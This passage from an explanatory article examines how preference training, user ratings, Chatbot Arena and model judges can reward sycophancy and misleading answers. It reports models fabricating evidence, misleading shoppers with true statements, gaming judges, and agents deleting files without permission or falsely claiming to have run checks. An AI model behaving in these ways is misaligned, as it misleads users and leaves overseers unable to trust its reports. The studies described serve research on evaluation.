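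### Related experiments since then

Several later studies test parts of the claim instead of repeating the whole experiment. It is unclear whether a policy fabricates evidence only when it lacks the facts. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) gave a model the full list of evidence in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model acted as prosecutor and was rewarded for how much it raised a juror's estimated probability of conviction. With a sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six after 100 training steps.

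Missing information can't explain that increase. But the training rewarded persuasion itself, more directly than ordinary preference training does. The juror and the auditor that counted the fabrications were also both language models. The trained prosecutors became worse at recognising their own fabrications, so Wei and colleagues attribute some of the increase to hallucination rather than deliberate deception.

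Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar gap in a model trained on a model judge's verdicts. The judge rewarded plausible answers, but comparing them with known answers that the judge couldn't see showed that they weren't necessarily correct. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80% but also increased misleading language, such as unverified claims and true statements chosen to give a false impression.

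Evidence from people is more mixed. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) showed 835 participants texts about ten political issues and measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its persuasiveness by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage of preference optimisation, using pairs of arguments that had moved readers by different amounts, added only 0.03.

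This is some evidence against the idea that preference training readily makes a model more persuasive. But the study had only about 167 people in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.2. The model also learned from a fixed set of arguments, so it had little chance to discover new ways of persuading people, unlike a policy trained with reinforcement learning. And political opinions have no answer key, so the study can't show whether people were misled.

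Other studies measure how well people spot errors, without training a model on their judgements. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements about what a piece of code should do. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. Poor explanations may have made them less accurate and more confident. The students who judged the APPS programs were therefore probably not unusual in missing errors.

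Explanations caused a similar problem in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), where people checked a model's answers about documents. Model-written explanations saved them time compared with reading the document unaided, but made them rely on the answers more and catch fewer wrong ones. Passages retrieved from the document also saved time, without the same increase in reliance. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026) found that model-written arguments for or against a claim shifted people's ratings of its plausibility in the direction argued, even on matters of common sense. Evaluators may therefore be better able to judge whether an answer is right from the source text than from the policy's argument for it.

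Another option is to show people the arguments for both answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this by asking people to judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two AI advisers argued for opposite answers, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% when a single adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer.

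## User ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users of a released chatbot rate answers to their own questions, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings both to help train an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, and to help decide whether to release it. The update was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

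### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory and to the use of user feedback.

One change in the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings-based reward contributed.

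Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unlike a choice between two answers, a thumbs-up may partly reflect a cheerful user or an easy question.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

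### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI had four kinds of checks. Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they had little bearing on flattery. This is what the other three found:

| Check | Result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, such as mathematics, coding and chat | Generally good | Sycophancy |
| A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new model and compare their reactions | Users seemed to like it | Whether the answers they liked were good for them |
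| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Any measure of how serious the problem was |

None of OpenAI's release evaluations tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for a while and its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

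The favourable results could all have been accurate, since a model can get better at mathematics and also flatter people more. The A/B tests probably did show that users liked the new model, but training had rewarded the model partly for being liked. Suppose the council has postponed its vote on a new bridge, but a user thinks the bridge has been approved and asks for advice on opening a café beside it. An answer that accepts the mistake and praises the plan may well earn a thumbs-up, because the user learns about the postponement only later.

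Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said users preferred the winning candidate's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily, so counting return visits wouldn't have helped either.

An average can also hide a serious fault in a minority of conversations. Lambert raises the possibility that the new model was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. In that case, most users would have been right to prefer it.

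The expert testers' impressions were the only warning, and they were vague. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. But training hadn't optimised the model to please the testers, which gave their impressions an advantage over the A/B tests.

This case is weak evidence that experts' impressions should always decide a release. It is well known because the testers were right, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often testers had similar doubts about models that turned out fine. When testers have such doubts, it is reasonable to delay the release and write a test for the suspected problem. A few hundred prompts in which users state false beliefs or describe bad plans would probably have shown whether the doubts were justified.

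### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which optimising a reward makes a policy more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. If the starting policy agrees with probability p, the best policy under the standard objective agrees with probability

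p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(score/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones, and β is the KL coefficient. Sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose the starting policy agrees with the café owner 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.1 higher than every correction. With β at 0.1, the optimised policy agrees 40% of the time, and with β at 0.05 it agrees 65% of the time. If the starting policy never agreed, the optimised policy would never agree either.

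When optimisation is light, only the average scores matter, but heavier optimisation also depends on the highest scores. Suppose corrections always score 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.2 and the tenth scores 1. Corrections then score higher on average. Light optimisation, with β at 1, lowers the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 17%, but heavier optimisation, with β at 0.1, raises it to 79%. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only a lightly optimised policy, would wrongly expect heavier optimisation to make agreeing answers less common.

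The bias in the scores comes from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, agreement gets the higher average score when the average log-odds of raters preferring it are positive. Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs and still give it a lower average score, because strong preferences for the correction in a few pairs can outweigh weak preferences for agreement in many.

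In a test of how often reward models favour agreement with false beliefs, a model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and public reward models scored them. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, but a company that relied on the overall average would miss the prompts where they favoured agreement.

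Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, as with a thumbs button, because that person may share the misconception. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman making a similar suggestion, but the paper doesn't test it.

The paper's remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing is β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the first café example, it is 0.1, which equals the unfair advantage. Applying the penalty requires a program that detects such agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

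### Satisfied customers and misleading answers

*Machine Bullshit* found more misleading language in models after training for user satisfaction. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without caring whether it is true. The paper tested two small Llama models as shop assistants. A customer saw the prices of three products and asked about a feature they needed, while the assistant could see a list of features that was sometimes incomplete.

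The trained models came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, chose a product and gave the satisfaction ratings. Training on feedback given straight after the conversation increased the share of perfect ratings by 48%. *Machine Bullshit* reports that the same training increased paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%.

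In one conversation, the customer wanted a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before training, the assistant correctly named the two models that had one and recommended the cheaper, at $302. After training, it recommended a $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", although its information didn't specify that model's filter type.

The clearest results compare the assistant's claims with the product data. For one of the two models, the share of answers claiming that a product had the required feature changed as follows:

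| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The labels for misleading language are less certain. A model judge assigned them, and people given the same task agreed with each other only slightly more than chance. However, the judge matched the majority of ten people in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of language. On a separate set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, each type of misleading language increased by only 8 to 10%, so the large increases may be specific to a sales task that resembles the training.

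### What OpenAI changed, and what sycophancy tests find

After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat problems of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is qualitative. It planned to add an optional early-testing phase for users and give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

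For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on an offline test where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic responses fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. If the evaluations scored sycophancy the same way as the training reward, they could miss the same kinds of flattery. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added evaluations, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

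Outside researchers test several different behaviours that they call sycophancy. SycEval challenges a model's correct answers and counts how often it abandons them. Tests from Perez and colleagues have the user state an opinion and count how often the model endorses it. ELEPHANT measures how often a model validates the user or accepts the assumptions in a question. It also presents each side of a personal conflict separately to see whether the model tells both people they are in the right.

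Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, connected such tests with user ratings. They gave GPT-5.4-mini three sets of instructions, plus a version with none, and 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions. The last column shows how much higher people rated their satisfaction, on a five-point scale, than people who talked to the accuracy-first version:

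| Instructions | Accepts the user's assumptions | Tells both sides they are in the right | Correct after repeated challenges | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 20% | 19% | 82% | – |
| None | 50% | 25% | 60% | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 59% | 41% | 45% | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 72% | 63% | 9% | +0.52 |

User ratings didn't differ significantly between the version with no instructions and the strongly agreeable one, which gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure. An ordinary knowledge test wouldn't have shown the difference either, since all four versions scored 53% or 54% when nobody argued with them. OpenAI's offline evaluations could have looked good for the same reason.

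The ratings and the accuracy scores come from different tasks, so the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions changed the model's warmth as well as its willingness to agree, so users may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its disagreement. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions of the model.

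Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three benchmarks on three open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One model's tendency to endorse users' opinions rose much more, from 82% to 94%, in a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

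This is good evidence that preference data doesn't cause all sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out the thumbs reward as a cause. The models learned from fixed sets of preferences, whereas OpenAI had added a reward based on its own users' reactions.

### What user ratings are good for

Users know what they were trying to do, which InstructGPT's labelers often had to guess. A popular product also has many users, and they ask about things that no test set includes. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. User feedback after the release also helped the company notice the fault within two days.

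*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) makes the case for user ratings with data from Meta's chatbot, where users can mark a response with a heart. Only about 0.1% of responses get one, but new users who gave hearts more often were more likely to still be active in their second week. Meta also trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it to score responses to 10,000 fixed prompts from ten new versions of the chatbot that hadn't been optimised for hearts. Each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with its rate of hearts in A/B tests.

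Meta then trained two versions on this reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, the version with the larger weight on hearts got 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. With the smaller weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%. The version with the larger weight also learned to say goodbye more often, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, sometimes when the user didn't want to leave. Per million messages, that is about 280 more hearts and 21,000 more messages containing "bye".

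User ratings therefore seem more trustworthy for comparing models that were not trained on them. A company that trains on user ratings needs another measure, preferably one collected after the user has found out whether the answer was good.

Liang and colleagues tested this with 200 people in the simulated shop. Half talked to a model trained on immediate feedback. The other half talked to a model trained on feedback that the simulated customer gave after seeing how the purchase had turned out. Participants rated the service once after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements:

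| Training feedback | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, but the second ratings differed by more than a point. An A/B test that ended after the first ratings would have given no reason to prefer either model.

A real shop could use returned products in the same way, and the developer of a coding assistant could check whether its changes were still in use a month later. For personal advice, a company could ask users weeks later how their decision turned out. These signals are slower and harder to trace to a single answer, and many users would ignore the question. They can also miss harm to other people, because they come only from the user. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic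 advice about personal conflicts made users more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

Long-term use is a weaker substitute, because people may return to a chatbot for its flattery. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Some protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. Their loyalty shows that they valued the model, but not whether its advice had helped them.

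## Crowd votes and model judges in Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval

ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from OpenAI's own users, who see only the models OpenAI chooses. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one or call a tie. According to LMSYS's original announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the site reveals the models' names after the vote, and only votes cast while the names are hidden count. Arena began as an academic project. It is now a company that investors valued at $1.7 billion in early 2026, as The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports.

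Developers don't write the prompts or choose the voters, but they choose which version of a model to enter, and Arena gives them conversation data from its tests of their unreleased models. They can also train on Arena's published votes, as Wen and colleagues did for one of their reward models. Arena's votes on a model are therefore not necessarily independent of the signal used to train it.

Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, so a win over a strong opponent raises a model's score more than a win over a weak one. The scores use the chess rating scale, so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%.

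### Llama 4 and private testing

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. This confused users, who found it worse than some lower-ranked models, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles, added the released version to the site and promised to update its rules.

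Meta had also tested many other versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million battles and found 27 private Meta variants on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Google had ten private variants in the first three months of 2025. Developers could see each variant's score and release only the best one. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in few battles.

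### How much does picking the best variant help?

Suppose a developer enters several copies of the same model. Their true scores are equal, but luck makes their measured scores differ. Against evenly matched opponents, a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the least that Arena requires. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 27 copies will look about 22 points better than it is:

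| Identical copies tested | Average excess of the best, 1,000 votes each | Average excess of the best, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The excess shrinks as new votes arrive. If the winning copy from the 27 collects another 9,000 votes and Arena pools them with the first 1,000, the average excess falls to about 2 points.

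Arena's reply to the paper gives a similar estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced a much larger gain, about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary box in their paper gives about 100 points from ten. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that the result depends on the assumed size of those differences.

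Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models in Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. This shows that luck alone can move a model several places. It doesn't show that Arena's error bars are wrong, because, as Arena points out, the two confidence intervals, roughly ±20 points each, overlap. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

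If variants really differ, fresh votes won't remove the advantage of picking the best one. Arena approves of this, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But picking the variant with the most votes is best-of-n applied to whole policies, with voters in place of the reward model. The winner may be the most useful variant or, as the Llama 4 episode suggests, the one that best suits the voters' habits. Willison also objects that hiding the other variants' scores encourages developers to game the ranking and conceals how well they are building useful models.

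### Access to Arena's data

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google's 19.2%. In the first months of 2025, models from these two companies appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the small developer Reka. Arena objected that the paper undercounts open models, which by Arena's count make up 40.9% of the total. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since the paper lists fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models released with only their weights (29.7%), and the two together come to 38.6%.

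More Arena data can help a developer train for Arena. Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data in the mixture, 42.7% when it made up 30% and 49.9% when it made up 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% and 65.9% with the other two mixtures. Arena replies that no people voted in this experiment, so it can't show how much a model would gain on the live site. The experiment shows that training on Arena's data can raise scores on similar prompts without improving general knowledge. Prompts also recur on Arena, where 7.3% of those Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

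### What Arena changed

Arena's current rulebook, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and see the results privately. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until they collect enough votes after release. This addresses most of the luck involved in picking the highest-scoring variant, but not the tuning of variants to please voters.

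Public models now usually have an equal chance of appearing in a battle. Under the September 2025 rules (LMArena, 2025), higher-scoring models were more likely to appear.

Arena also adjusts scores for style features, such as length and formatting, by adding terms for them to the Bradley-Terry fit. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for summary length in the same way. The right correction depends on the task. Arena went back to an unadjusted fit for its search ranking in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

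In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two other biases, which it had found in battles that start partway through a conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Arena can correct these biases because it can record an answer's position and a model's maker, but it has no such simple record of whether an answer flatters the user or invents a source.

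### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the top-ranked model. Testing every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking to check the result. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes swapped the first- and second-place models, both versions of GPT-4.

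In both votes, the second-placed model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect on a Bradley-Terry fit. If a model is expected to beat an opponent 90% of the time, a loss lowers its score about nine times as much as a win raises it.

This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never matter. The result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. It is a good reason to ignore small gaps at the top, but not to doubt the gap between first place and 40th. When the same test was run on a record of 109,892 basketball games, removing 17 games changed the top team.

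The Arena ranking was still fragile when a language model judged the battles instead of people, and removing 9 of 49,938 verdicts changed the leader. MT-bench, which uses 80 designed questions and expert raters, was much more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the careful questions and expert raters may explain this, but MT-bench also covered only six models, which probably differed more in quality.

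### AlpacaEval and the effect of length

Arena needs at least 1,000 votes per model, and collecting them is too slow and expensive for testing every small change during development. AlpacaEval uses a model judge instead. The evaluated model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares each pair of answers and gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

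The judge favours long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had the baseline model compete against its own ordinary answers. It won 22.9% of the time when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. They therefore fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is:

log-odds of winning = difference between the models + b × tanh(d) + effect of the instruction

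Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, measured in standard deviations. Because tanh levels off, a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and three as nearly 1. Setting d to zero gives the estimated win rate at equal length. After this correction, the concise version scored 41.9% and the detailed version 51.6%. The detailed version's log-odds of winning fell from 0.59 to 0.06, so length explained nearly all of its apparent advantage.

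Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, which wrote fairly short answers, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Some open models trained on preferences fell, which fits the idea that developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

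The correction needs both long and short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model's answers are all long, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

A correlation of 0.98 is impressive, but the 38 models differed widely in ability, which makes them easier to rank. It is also weak evidence of how accurate individual verdicts are. In Frick and colleagues' study, GPT-4o did much worse on individual verdicts than on rankings.

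The correlation was also measured on models that produce real answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every instruction achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, more than twice Claude 3 Opus's score. It also did very well on MT-bench and an automatic version of ArenaHard. Any human reader would have rejected that answer at once. The researchers designed it to fool the judge, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary models do the same, but it shows how far a judge's score can depart from quality once someone optimises for it.

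### Judges that favour a position or a relative

A judge with position bias favours an answer because it comes first or second. AlpacaEval randomises the order so that the bias doesn't consistently favour either model, but the bias still pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 20% of pairs and judges the rest on their merits. A model that deserves to win 70% of the time will score 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 70%, or 66%. Judging each pair in both orders would show which verdicts depend on position.

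Judges also tend to prefer their own answers. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Mistral Large had a length-controlled win rate of 32.7% against GPT-4 Turbo. With Mistral Large as the judge, that rose to 45.5%. But Mistral Large also raised the win rates of three other models by about 7 points on average, so only about 6 of its own 13 extra points look like self-preference. The ranking of the models didn't change, and Dubois and colleagues conclude that self-preference is often smaller than the differences between models.

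Later work suggests that the bias hasn't gone away. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues tested nine judges on more than 5,000 prompts and answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models in their families. In September 2026, Arena reported that model judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose them. At that rate, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of pairs, the model would choose them in 68%.

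These figures are hard to interpret because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason*, note that earlier studies mostly used subjective tasks, where nobody can say which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists*, identify a flaw in the usual experiments and estimate that correcting it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. Some published estimates of self-preference are therefore probably too high. Arena's comparison with human choices avoids part of the problem, since people can also recognise a better answer.

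Using a judge from another company helps only if the policy hasn't learned from that judge. Developers often train models on text that a stronger model wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues (2026) found that judges favour these "student" models when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training text. They consider this bias harder to detect than previously identified biases. To rule it out, an evaluator would need to know where the training text came from, and developers don't always disclose that.

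### A judge trained on Arena's votes

Since July 2026, Arena has used a reward model to rate new models before enough people have voted. Arena trained it on millions of its own votes and says it predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than leading general-purpose models. In one test, Arena trained the reward model on data through April 2026 and used it to rate models released later. Its ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the live scores, and it picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their true scores were over 10 points apart.

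This is strong evidence that the reward model can predict votes, but weaker evidence of quality, especially for a policy trained on the same votes. If most voters prefer the bridge summary with the invented council vote, the policy and the reward model will both learn that preference, and later human votes will agree with the reward model's score.

Developers can already train on Arena's votes at this scale. In October 2026, Arena described using 5 million of them, along with rewards for meeting explicit criteria, to train the image generator FLUX.2-dev. The model then reached second place on Arena's own ranking. Its images may well be better, but the ranking is evidence only that voters like them.

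Arena has begun to measure things that votes can miss. In July 2026 it launched a ranking that considers factual accuracy as well as preference. In October it published an index based on 90,000 sessions in which models carried out tasks for users. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

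## Evaluators that share the errors of the training signal

A reward model trained on Arena's votes can repeat the voters' mistakes, and human judges can repeat the mistakes in training data too, as the labelers who liked copied sentences did in 2019. The general argument has four steps:

1. A rating reflects the intended quality plus error. Some of the error is random, and some is systematic, such as trust in a confident tone.
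2. Training that raises the rating selects for quality and for systematic error.
3. An evaluator with the same systematic error gives credit for both.
4. A higher score from that evaluator therefore doesn't show, by itself, that quality has risen.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that, for reward models, "training and evaluation failures will be correlated" because human approval supplies the signal for both. The survey lists this among the problems that researchers could reduce with better methods, without abandoning RLHF.

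New raters can share the old ones' instructions, misconceptions or lack of time, so hiring different people for the evaluation may not invalidate step 3 of the argument. *Open Problems* also notes that human workers increasingly pass their tasks to chatbots, in which case some of a human panel's judgments come from models.

Training and evaluation can also share an error when both ask raters which of two answers is better. In an example from the survey, answers of type A are worth 1 and answers of type B are worth 10. Raters always value A correctly, but they recognise B's value only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it 0. B's ratings average 4, yet A wins 60% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to comparisons will favour A, and so will a win rate from new raters who overlook the same things. Asking for scores instead would show that B has the higher average, although people find scores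 harder to give consistently.

### How much a shared error inflates the gain

In a simple model, an output's rating is the sum of its quality and an independent error, both normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 1/3. The rating then has a variance of 4/3 and a standard deviation of 1.15. Quality accounts for three quarters of the rating's variance, so each extra point of rating corresponds to 0.75 extra points of quality on average.

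Now draw 16 outputs for each prompt and keep the one with the highest rating. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so

gain in rating = 1.77 × 1.15 = 2.04

gain in quality = 0.75 × 2.04 = 1.53

The remaining 0.51 is error. A judge with exactly the same error measures a gain of 2.04, which has the correct sign but is a third too large. A judge whose errors are unrelated to those in training measures a gain of 1.53 on average, even if its individual verdicts are noisy. If the judge's error is equally large and has a correlation of 0.5 with the error in training, the measured gain is 1.78.

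The inflation is harder to see in win rates. The judge with the shared error prefers the selected output to a fresh random one 94% of the time, while a perfect judge would prefer it about 90% of the time.

Under this model, one can also check for errors that training exploited by comparing the training raters' scores with those of a judge that had no part in training. If the judge reports a much smaller gain on the same scale, the difference is probably exploited error. If both report the same gain, the ratings may be sound or the judge may share the raters' errors, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine which.

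### When the direction is wrong too

In this example, the shared error exaggerates the gain but doesn't reverse it, because the error is small and unrelated to quality. Quality and error could instead trade off, as when words used to sound authoritative in a 48-token summary leave less room for facts. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their correlation is −0.75. Selecting the highest-rated of 16 outputs then raises the rating by 2.50 but lowers quality by 0.62.

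In a normal model like this one, quality can fall only if the error varies more than quality does. Training can lead to this because once a policy has stopped writing off-topic or garbled answers, the remaining answers may differ little in quality but a lot in polish.

The direction can also go wrong when errors are rare but very large. Suppose the error is zero for 99% of outputs and 10 for the other 1%, whatever their quality. Moving from the best of 16 to the best of 100 then makes the policy worse, although its rating more than doubles:

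| Error in the rating | Outputs drawn | Gain a judge with the same error reports | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and independent | 16 | 2.04 | 1.53 |
| Large, trades off with quality | 16 | 2.50 | −0.62 |
| Rare and very large | 16 | 2.9 | 1.51 |
| Rare and very large | 100 | 7.3 | 1.09 |

An overrated output turns up for 15% of prompts with 16 draws and 63% with 100. When one turns up, it is selected whether or not it is good. The selected outputs are still better than average here because the overrated outputs are no worse than the rest. If they were worse, like the summaries with invented votes, heavy selection could reduce quality below its level without selection.

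A developer can't tell from the ratings which row applies, because the rating rises in all of them. Someone has to measure quality another way, at least on a sample of outputs. The sample should come from the optimised policy, where overrated outputs are common.

### Can people be wrong about what they want?

One objection is that the "systematic errors" researchers find in ratings are just preferences the researchers don't share. The goal was to do what people want, the raters said what they wanted, and no higher authority exists to overrule them.

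This is mostly right for matters of taste. If readers consistently find one ending to a story more moving than another, nobody can show that they are wrong. The researchers who disliked copied summaries in 2019 were partly in this position.

But the rater who chose the summary with the invented vote wanted to know what the council had done, and would choose differently after seeing the article. The rating was therefore wrong by the rater's own standard, not merely by a researcher's. *Open Problems* makes a similar distinction between what people approve of and what benefits them.

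Most real tasks involve both taste and fact. An evaluator can use people's preferences to decide whether the bridge summary should be dry or lively, and check the article to see whether the council voted. This is better than asking for one overall verdict on both. Even taste can depend on information. For example, a reader may like a story until they see twenty more with the same opening line.

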